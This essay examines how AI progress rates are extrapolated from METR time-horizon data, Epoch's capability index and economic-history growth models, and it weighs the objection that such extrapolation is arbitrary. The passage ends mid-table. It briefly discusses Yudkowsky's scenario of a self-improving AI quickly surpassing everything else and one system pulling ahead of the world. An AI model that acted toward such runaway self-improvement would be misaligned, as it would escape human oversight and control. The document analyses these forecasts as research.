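# Estimating the rate of AI progress from past growth trends, and the objection that such extrapolation is arbitrary

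## What does it mean to read a growth rate for AI off past data?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a growth rate. An analyst picks something measurable, such as the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete or the output of the world economy, works out how fast it grew over some past period, and applies that rate to the future. This is a form of extrapolation, which means extending a pattern fitted to past data to dates or conditions the data don't cover.

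Critics often call this kind of extrapolation arbitrary, because another analyst could have picked a different measure, period or curve and reached a different forecast. Some go further and say that nobody can know how fast AI will progress. Judging either objection requires a few terms and a clear understanding of what someone claims when they quote a growth rate for AI.

### Three claims in one sentence

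"AI doubles every four months" means that some measured quantity doubles every four months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the length of tasks AI systems can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Anthropic says that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks.

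A claim about AI progress based on past growth can combine a measurement, a forecast and an interpretation. The measurement covers particular models on particular tests, and anyone who doubts it can recheck the tests. The words "if the trend holds" introduce the forecast, which careful testing cannot guarantee because all the tests are in the past. The interpretation is a view of what the measured number means for the world outside the tests.

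The interpretation is easy to miss because it lies in ordinary words such as "reliably" and "tasks." Anthropic uses the word "reliably," but its 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 matches an estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and few people would call that reliable. The estimate also covers a narrower range of work than "tasks" suggests, since it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says plainly that an eight-hour result would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Readers have drawn such conclusions anyway. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who take METR's chart as proof that human-level AI is close, worriers who take it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief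 executives who have changed strategy because they believe AI might replace whole departments.

Someone can accept the measurement but reject the forecast, perhaps because they expect progress to reach a limit, or accept both and still deny that the number means much. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes roughly the second position in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he objects to drawing conclusions about tasks in general from software tasks. Much of the public argument about AI growth rates goes wrong because one side attacks the interpretation while the other defends the measurement.

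### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth rate is the proportion by which a quantity increases per unit of time, for instance 5% a year. When the quantity grows quickly, people find it easier to state the doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, the value after a time t is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting value and d is the doubling time, in the same unit as t. A doubling time of d days multiplies the quantity by 2^(365/d) in a year. Four months therefore means a factor of 8 a year, and seven months a factor of about 3.3.

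If the task length starts at 12 hours and doubles every four months, after a year it is 12 × 2^(12/4) = 96 hours, or a little under two and a half working weeks of 40 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it is about 39 hours, or roughly one working week. The first figure is about two and a half times the second. After two years the figures are 768 hours and about 129 hours, a ratio of about six.

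The same formula gives the doubling time from past data. For two measurements a time t apart, the doubling time is t divided by the number of doublings between them, which is log₂(h(t)/h₀). Anthropic's last two examples, an hour and a half and 12 hours, differ by a factor of 8. That is three doublings in a year, or one every four months, which matches the rate Anthropic states. Its first two examples differ by a factor of more than 22, or one doubling every 2.7 months. By themselves, the three examples suggest that growth slowed, although Anthropic gives them in a passage about growth speeding up. Three rounded figures from one company's models are far too few to establish a slowdown or a speedup, and analysts normally fit a line through many models. But the comparison shows how much the estimated rate can depend on which points are used.

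Charts of such quantities usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances up the axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 hour to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d, which is a straight line with slope 1/d, so we can estimate the doubling time d by finding the line's slope.

An error in the level of the measurements need not affect the estimated growth rate. Suppose the testers overstate every task length by a factor of ten. The whole line is then too high, but its slope is the same, and so is the doubling time. The forecast dates do change. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so an analyst who assumes a four-month doubling time will expect any given milestone about 13 months too early. An error that grows or shrinks over the years is a worse problem because it changes the slope.

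### Three shapes of growth

The formula above describes exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. Two other growth patterns often come up in arguments about AI.

An S-curve, also known as a logistic curve or sigmoid, starts out exponential, passes a point of fastest increase (the inflection point) and levels off at a ceiling. One way to write it is

h(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/d))

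where K is the ceiling and m the date of the inflection point, at which the quantity has reached half of K. Long before m the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with doubling time d. Even at a tenth of its ceiling, the quantity is still growing at nine-tenths of its original percentage rate.

Superexponential growth goes the other way: the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is the kind that would reach infinity at a finite date T, and its simplest formula is

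h(t) = C / (T − t)

with C a constant. Here each doubling uses up half of the time that remains. If T lies eight years off, the next doubling takes four years, the one after it two, then one. No real quantity becomes infinite, so anyone who fits such a curve has to expect it to fail at some point before T. The serious question is how far growth would get before that happened.

### Two measures of AI capability

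METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so a two-hour time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. METR notes that when AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives each model a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), computed from results on 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). It estimates which tests are harder by comparing the results of models that have taken several of them, and a model scores higher if it does better on the harder tests.

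### Outside view and inside view

A forecaster who takes the outside view predicts from the record of similar cases, without modeling the causes in the case at hand. To estimate the cost of a new railway tunnel, for example, the forecaster looks up how far past tunnels overran their budgets. A forecaster who takes the inside view starts from the causes at work in this particular tunnel, such as the rock, the contractor and the drilling machine. An outside-view forecast depends entirely on its reference class, which is the set of past cases used for comparison.

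The reference class is fairly obvious for tunnels but not for AI. Different forecasters may compare AI with other software, with electricity, or with the invention of farming. The economist Robin Hanson drew his comparison from the history of the world economy, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disputed that such a history could settle the matter.

Extending the trend in AI test results is a narrow outside view, because it compares AI only with its own recent past. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, extended the trend three years and forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper called this forecast naive. The forecast did not account for what was driving the trend, and the paper acknowledged that something might slow it down. An inside view would have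 to estimate how much computing power companies will buy, how quickly researchers will find better methods, and how much AI systems will speed up AI research itself.

### Four complaints about arbitrariness

A choice is arbitrary, in the sense used here, when the analyst has no reason for it that should persuade someone who chose differently. For the objection to succeed, the choice must also make a large difference to the estimated growth rate, because an arbitrary choice does no harm if every reasonable alternative gives about the same rate. The objection covers at least four separate complaints, which call for different answers.

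One complaint is about which past trend to use. Test results have grown at one rate, spending on computer chips at another and the world economy at a far slower one, and there is a case for extrapolating from each. The political writer Richard Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who regard AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while a critic of his extrapolates capability measures and gets very short timelines.

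The growth rate also depends on the period chosen. The seven-month doubling time covers 2019 to 2025, and the four-month figure describes more recent years. Epoch AI starts its trend line in September 2024 and finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since. It starts there because that month brought the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch gives 6 points a year for models without this feature. Someone who expects no second change of that kind could fairly question using a period that began with one to predict future growth.

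Some critics suspect that AI progress is following an S-curve and that forecasters have fitted an exponential to its lower half. METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that nothing so far suggests a slowdown. This is a good reason to describe past growth as exponential, but a weaker reason to expect exponential growth in future. As METR also explains, when a logistic (S-shaped) curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

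The choice of yardstick is the hardest of the four to settle with more data, because the yardstick can determine the shape of the growth. The ECI has no natural unit. Epoch AI chose a scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and grants that a value on its own is an abstract number. Progress since late 2024 is a straight line on this scale but an exponential on METR's. The two are compatible, since Ho and colleagues found that equal steps in their capability score correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb of about five ECI points per doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that makes one doubling every 4.3 months. So "14 points a year" and "doubling every four months or so" express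 nearly the same finding, though only the second sounds explosive.

Hours look like a more natural unit than points, but a tenfold gain in hours is not equally hard everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR (2026) also concedes, in a note on the limits of the measure, that the kind of task its suite should represent is not very well defined, so different reasonable extrapolations could produce quite different trends.

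### Why the rate matters, and who disagrees

The growth rate we estimate affects how long we think we have to prepare. Going from 12-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, AI would get there in the second half of 2028 if the doubling time is four months, and in the middle of 2030 if it is seven. Laws, safety research and retraining programmes can easily take longer than the roughly 22 months between those dates.

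*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, describes a wide range of expert opinion. Some credible forecasters expect AI that can do most economically valuable work within one to four years. The latest large survey of AI researchers at the time of writing had a median forecast of 2047 for a similar but more demanding milestone. Sarma and colleagues observe that if the early dates are right, much of the institutional preparation they recommend would have to happen in a fraction of the time or would come too late.

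In November 2026, METR reported that development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support the conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates dramatically change when things happen, and that a plan that works for only one date is a bad plan.

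METR and Epoch AI supply most of the measurements in this dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their own models and have a commercial interest in how people read them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects runaway progress in 2027. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, and Ajeya Cotra of METR also think very rapid progress may be close. Mother Jones notes, however, that the most extreme dates remain outliers even among people who fear such outcomes. Marcus and Naam doubt that test results carry over to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tests themselves and the use of a small group of people's working times to set the scale.

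## Can growth rates from economic history tell us how fast AI will grow?

METR's measurements cover AI models released since 2019, while estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce in a year, go back two million years. The growth rate has risen over that time, with the economy taking hundreds of thousands of years to double in the era of early foragers and about twenty years today. Some forecasters think AI could cause the next such increase, and they use the size of the earlier increases to estimate how fast the economy would then grow.

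### Hanson's three growth modes

The best-known attempt is Hanson's (1998) *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper he revised until the end of 2000. It describes economic history as three long periods of exponential growth, or growth modes: hunting (or foraging), farming and industry. The underlying doubling time stays the same within each mode but falls sharply from one mode to the next.

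Nobody measured world product before the last century or two. The economist Brad De Long estimated it for earlier dates from population figures, using a simple relation between how fast the population grew and how much the average person produced. Hanson used De Long's series but replaced the figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which he regarded as forty-year-old speculation, with two newer population estimates. That gave him 54 data points, two of which cover everything before 10,000 BC, more than 99% of the period.

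He then looked for three exponentials that together reproduce the series. To join two of them, x and y, he used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula adds x and y. A large a makes the total switch abruptly from the slow exponential to the fast one, and a small a makes the change gradual. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry, so the change to farming was sudden and the change to industry is still going on. Hanson thought this made sense, because farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while better farming freed workers for industry.

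The fitted doubling times are about 224,000 years for foraging, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one did. His forecast for the next mode's doubling time is therefore 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, divided by the earlier speed-up.

| Change | Doubling time before and after | Speed-up | Next doubling time |
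|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging to farming | 224,000 years to 909 years | 246 | 329 / 246 = 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years to 6.3 years | 144 | 329 / 144 = 2.3 weeks |
| Animal brains to foraging | 34 million years to 224,000 years | 152 | 329 / 152 = 2.2 weeks |

Hanson's own figure for the last row is 2.1 weeks; the difference is due to rounding. He wrote that the result "suggests a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

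The precision comes from having so few cases, since history contains only two changes from one economic mode to another. The third row comes from fossils, which show that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and Hanson concedes that this isn't obviously growth in world product. If the logarithms of such speed-ups follow a bell curve, a standard 95% prediction interval based on the two economic cases runs from a doubling time of 12 years to one of less than an hour. Adding the animal brains narrows it to between three days and eight weeks, so most of the apparent precision depends on whether they belong in the comparison.

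The forecast also depends on how Hanson joined the exponentials. When he added them, he needed four to get a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which earlier speed-up it repeats. The two versions have the same number of adjustable parameters. Hanson preferred the CES version because its total squared error is 8.5% smaller and because he found it hard to say what a mode with a 58-year doubling time would be. These are sensible but weak reasons for dropping every possibility longer than about two weeks. In an earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson had put the next doubling time between one month and four years.

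Nobody has seen the world economy double in 6.3 years, either. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling roughly every 15 years. He attributed the gap to the slow change to industry, which he expected to pass its midpoint in 2020. His formula implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to Roodman (2020) in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. De Long's series allows for better and more varied goods, but extending that allowance to 2019 raises the growth only to about 2.3-fold.

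This error has a large effect because the calculation uses the industrial doubling time twice, as the starting point and in the speed-up. If the next speed-up equals the last one, the next doubling time is 6.3 × (6.3 / 909) years, which is the 2.3 weeks in the table. The economy actually took 19 years to double, about three times as long. Using that figure makes the forecast about nine times as long, at 19 × (19 / 909) = 0.4 years, or nearly five months.

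Hanson ran a hindcast, using only data up to 1900 to forecast twentieth-century growth and comparing the result with what happened. The sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, gave only 22-fold. But industry was already well under way in 1900, so this doesn't test whether the method can forecast a shift to an unknown new growth mode.

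An economist in 1700 who knew Hanson's figures for foraging and farming would have seen growth speed up once, by a factor of 246. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by 246, she would have forecast a next doubling time of 3.7 years. The modern economy takes 15 to 20 years to double, so her forecast would have been four or five times too fast, but much closer than a forecast that the doubling time would stay at 909 years. One trial is very little evidence, but it favours taking another jump seriously while distrusting the exact figure.

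The date of such a jump is even less certain. Hanson first assumed that each mode multiplies world product by about the same amount before the next one takes over. Under this assumption, the two economic modes gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both already past, and the brain data gave 2072. A different assumption about what stays the same gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. He later restated the forecast in a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, as an economy that doubles every month or faster within a century or so.

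### Hyperbolic growth

Hanson's jumps could also be bumps on a smooth curve. Suppose the growth rate rises steadily with the size of the economy:

g = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, g is its growth rate, and s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is above 0, growth is superexponential and y reaches infinity at a finite date. If B is 1, y follows the simple hyperbola C / (T − t).

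The usual explanation for such a curve is a loop between people and ideas. A larger population contains more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Inventions raise output, and as long as most people live near subsistence, more output lets more people survive. As Roodman recounts, the economist Michael Kremer built this loop into a model in 1993 and fitted it to population estimates going back a million years. For the years up to 1960, he estimated B at about 1.2.

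Roodman fitted a similar equation to world product since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century can affect all later ones. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. When his model starts from the world product of 2019, the median date at which world product reaches infinity is 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar pattern, equivalent to a B of 0.5 to 0.75.

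Roodman takes the equation's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it leaves out something that would start to matter as growth sped up, such as natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that economic activity wears down, the simulated economy shot up and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is probably less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could either take off or crash.

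Roodman's date of 2047 depends on an assumption that recent growth contradicts. His model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy and doesn't use the recent growth rate. Without the random shocks, the equation implies that the time left before infinity is 1 / (B × g), where g is the growth rate. World product doubled in the 19 years to 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. With B at 0.55, that leaves about 50 years and puts infinity near 2069, more than twenty years after Roodman's date. For infinity to be 28 years away in 2019, the economy would already have had to be growing at about 6.5% a year.

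Roodman reports this mismatch himself. Growth was faster than his model predicted between 1820 and 1913, and has been slower since 1960. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, he points out that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation. That is a fair reason not to treat sixty years of slower growth as permanent, but it doesn't make the model's projected date reliable, because the model can't predict when a slowdown will end.

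The date also depends on the data used. When Roodman included estimates going back a million years, he got 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used figures for every tenth year or every year after 1950. World population on its own gave 2175. A version based on De Long's series, which stops in 2000, gave 2022. Hanson had also tried a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, but its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his modes. A similar fit to world population, made in 1960, had given November 2026.

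Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve describe the same past but imply different futures. If Hanson is right, growth could stay near its present rate for decades, jump within a few years and then settle at a new and much faster rate. If Roodman's hyperbola is right, growth should speed up gradually and keep doing so. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, stresses that both make a dramatic acceleration this century plausible. He also grants that there is no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a pattern. The agreement between the two approaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on the same population estimates for most of the farming era.

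### How much do we know about the early economy?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and long-run growth, criticized those population estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He examined the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. His main complaint was that the figures are too poor to show this. He said that even for 1500 to 1800, the population totals for most of the world are guesses. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

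Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population figures that stop in 1700, and the exponent B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so farming societies may have grown at a constant average rate until the industrial revolution. In that case, the growth rate would have jumped then instead of rising gradually throughout history, as it does in Roodman's model. Garfinkel considered the two accounts about equally plausible and thought we may simply be very ignorant.

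Paul Christiano replied that constant growth fits the farming era badly. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before that, far more than is plausible even though the figures are very uncertain. But Christiano also pointed out that the argument is sensitive to the figure for the year 0. If the economy only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, constant growth would imply about 100-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is much easier to believe. Roodman used an uncertainty of plus or minus 75% for the year 1, so the figure could be wrong by enough to make that difference.

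Estimates of income per person are no more certain. De Long's method implies that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, but the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. Roodman checked how much such errors matter by lowering and then raising all the old figures in line with their uncertainty, and his median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little, but it is weaker evidence about an error in one important year, which is the central issue in the argument between Garfinkel and Christiano.

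The evidence for Hanson's foraging era is weaker. One of his two replacement figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. But when Roodman multiplied the paper's assumed inhabited area by its assumed population density, he got 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about the discrepancy, Weiss was quick to assume that his paper contained an error. The other figure, ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about how many people of that time were our ancestors, so the total population may have been much larger.

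If foragers did multiply at a constant rate, even large errors in the population estimates barely change the forecast. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, a popular account of the theory, Hanson gives a population of ten thousand two million years ago and four million ten thousand years ago, which implies 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. If the population started at a hundred thousand instead, there were 5.3 doublings, or one every 374,000 years. The speed-up at the start of farming then rises from about 250 to about 410, and the forecast for the next doubling time falls from 1.3 weeks to 0.8.

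More seriously, foragers may not have multiplied at a constant rate. If 9.65 million people were alive 750,000 years ago, the population later shrank by more than half, and Hanson had no steady foraging growth to measure. He admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor."

### Yudkowsky's objection about causes

In 2008, when he and Hanson wrote for the same blog, Yudkowsky raised an objection that better data wouldn't answer. He expected that an AI able to improve its own design could become vastly more capable than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson suggested checking whether this theory fitted past growth curves. Yudkowsky answered that underlying causes produce a growth curve, and that extending the curve becomes unreliable once those causes change.

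Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price. Human engineers design the chips, so the pace depends partly on how fast they think. If AI systems took over the work and thought a million times faster, they would do ten million years' worth of thinking in the next ten years. He found it absurd to expect that computing power would still double every eighteen months, which would make it grow a hundredfold over that decade.

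He called this kind of reasoning a weak inside view, which starts from causes but predicts only a direction. He was willing to say that progress should speed up, but not by how much or when, and several readers pressed him for a number.

One reader replied that computers had been helping to design chips for years, and that each generation was harder to design and needed more of this help to keep up the pace. The causes of Moore's law had therefore been changing all along, and the trend had continued anyway. This is a good point about trends that have already continued through several such changes. It is less convincing about Yudkowsky's example, because we can infer little from gradual improvements in design software about what would happen if the engineers themselves became a million times faster.

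Yudkowsky also asked why Hanson's transitions had happened, why they should resemble one another and whether the same causes were still at work. Hanson had partly answered this in his paper, suggesting that a new way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, as cities are impossible without enough surplus food. This would explain why the transitions came when they did, but not why each one should speed growth up more than a hundredfold, which the forecast of one or two weeks depends on.

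The kind of change that Yudkowsky described has already affected the hyperbolic model. The model's loop between people and ideas requires extra output to lead to extra people, but this stopped happening in the second half of the twentieth century. According to Roodman, women had an average of 4.97 children in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20, although the world had become much richer. Kremer's estimate of 1.2 for B used only the figures up to 1960, when this change was just beginning, so anyone who extended his curve was relying on a cause that was about to weaken.

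AI could restore the loop in another form. A second report from Open Philanthropy takes models that economists built to explain modern steady growth and assumes that machines can replace human labour very effectively. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more output, and the models typically predict explosive growth. This argument doesn't depend on estimates of the population in the year 0. Its weak point is the assumption about machines, and economic history has no example of machines that could replace nearly all workers.

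### Reference class tennis

In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that these arguments tend to stall in what he called "reference class tennis," in which each person has a favourite comparison for AI and answers every argument by returning to it. Hanson, who quotes the passage in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with other technologies that improve at the pace of Moore's law, and someone else compares it with natural evolution. Because the possible comparisons are unlimited, Yudkowsky would rather describe a particular AI system and discuss how it would work.

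Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has a different chance of living to 80 depending on whether we go by the figures for 60-year-olds, smokers or marathon runners. All three figures can be accurate, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of this problem affect other interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. He concluded that conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, is the basic kind.

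We should therefore state Hanson's forecast with its condition. If another jump in growth occurs and resembles the last two or three, the economy will double every week or two. The calculation doesn't give the probability that AI will set off such a jump. We might estimate that from the record of important new technologies, most of which, including railways and electricity, didn't multiply the world's growth rate a hundredfold.

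Hanson uses a similar argument against Yudkowsky. He says that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the growth rate has risen greatly, suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI that can redesign itself would be one more factor, so he argues that we should doubt it will cause a fourth jump unless we have a particular reason to think so. He also observes that the gains from each jump were more widely shared than those from the one before, which counts against a single machine in a basement overtaking the world. The two men disagreed most on this last point. Both expected machine intelligence to bring very fast growth, but Hanson thought the whole economy would speed up together.

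Hanson claims only that the past transitions provide a "useful if weak data-driven prior," a starting estimate to revise as evidence comes in, and he denies that he believes in one true analogy. He also argues that economists' categories deserve more trust than Yudkowsky's, because economists have used theirs on many real cases and have dropped or improved the ones that failed. Yudkowsky divides history by changes in the basic structure of whatever is doing the optimizing, such as natural selection or the human brain, and nobody has tested that division in the same way.

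This is a real answer to the charge of arbitrariness, since a record of successful use should matter even to someone who prefers another comparison. But economists tested their categories on economies in which people did all the thinking, and the dispute is about what happens when that is no longer true. Hanson's count of "dozens" of factors is also loose. Someone who counts only changes in what does the thinking will find very few cases, and one of them, the arrival of humans, is on Hanson's own list of jumps.

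### Which extrapolations does the objection defeat?

Yudkowsky objects to forecasts that extend a trend past a change in its causes, but he accepted that shorter forecasts can be reasonable. In 2008 he said he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's law to 2015, because the trend had been steady and he saw no particular reason to expect a break in those seven years. He added that even a steady trend can break. House prices, for example, had risen for a long time and then fallen without any deep change in how the housing market works.

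The same test works for trends in AI. Extending METR's time-horizon trend by a year or two is reasonable if researchers, computing power and money keep driving progress in about the same proportions. Extending it by ten years is much riskier, because AI systems may take over a large part of the research in that time, and there is some evidence that they have begun to speed it up. If they do take over that much, Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect faster progress. But a shortage of money or chips would also be a change in causes, and it would slow progress. Anyone who uses the objection to argue for a faster rate therefore has to show that the causes speeding progress up will outweigh those slowing it down.

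The economic forecasts are weaker. Hanson's figure of one or two weeks and Roodman's date of 2047 both require patterns from before modern industry to continue under unprecedented conditions, and growth over the last few decades has already departed from both. Economic history is still useful as a reply to people who think that growth of 3% or 4% a year is a law of nature. For nearly all of history the economy grew far more slowly than that, so a large change in the growth rate has happened before and could happen again.

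Even a perfect forecast of world product wouldn't give us a growth rate for AI. Hanson's calculation contains no information about AI, and he mentions computers only as a possible cause of the next jump. The two rates can also differ greatly. The length of tasks that AI systems can do has been doubling in months, while the economy takes about two decades to double. AI could keep improving at its present pace for years before the economy responded, or the economy could speed up after AI progress had slowed, as companies found uses for the systems they already had.

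Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions during their debate, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* grades the ones that could be judged fifteen years later. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, was a poor route to AI, and seems to have been right that AI would come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson did better on how the field would develop. He expected AI designs to become more alike and improvements in one system to help others. He also put more weight on computing power than Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

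The review puts Hanson slightly ahead and credits his habit of relying on ideas that have already produced correct predictions. Some readers disagreed. One thought Yudkowsky had won the point about sharing knowledge between AI systems, and another gave him a clear advantage for expecting AI to arrive fairly soon and to be very general. All these grades concern how people would build AI. The debate's main question, whether one system would suddenly pull ahead or the whole economy would speed up together, was still open when the review appeared.

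## How fast have AI capabilities grown, and how much does the answer depend on the analyst's choices?

Economic history contains no data on AI systems, so forecasters who want a growth rate for AI usually measure the systems themselves. Their data go back only to 2019, but they are easier to check than population estimates for the Stone Age because METR publishes its data and code. Anyone can alter one choice in the calculation and see how much the growth rate changes.

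METR's newest estimate, published on 20 November 2026, is that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Its first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Some of the difference comes from faster progress and some from changes in how METR measures it. To separate the two, we need to know how the calculation works.

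### From timing people to a doubling time

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. According to Fithian, METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

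The AI system then attempts every task six times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, the time that experts needed was a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. METR uses this relationship to fit a logistic curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's probability of success, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable model has a larger α, and β describes how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

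If β is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, each doubling of the task length halves the odds of success. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and two doublings reduce those to even odds, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. This ratio is realistic. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, an 80% horizon of 4 hours, and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

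Choosing an 80% success rate instead of 50% therefore makes the horizon much shorter. But if β is the same for every model, this choice shortens every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. METR lets β differ between models and still finds very similar trends at the two levels. Fithian tried a single β for all models, and on 11 of 12 measures this version predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

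A 50% horizon describes a model's average success rate on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the last step, METR takes the models that were the best available when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per day. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Fithian, who criticizes how METR estimates the horizons, accepts the exponential growth as a finding.

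### The starting year

In January 2026, METR revised its tasks in a release called Time Horizon 1.1 and published doubling times for several periods. The table applies each doubling time to a model with a 16-hour horizon and adds the November estimate.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, new tasks (old results for the earliest models) | 196.5 days | 58 hours |
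| Since 2023, old tasks | 165.3 days | 74 hours |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 130.8 days | 111 hours |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 108.9 days | 163 hours |
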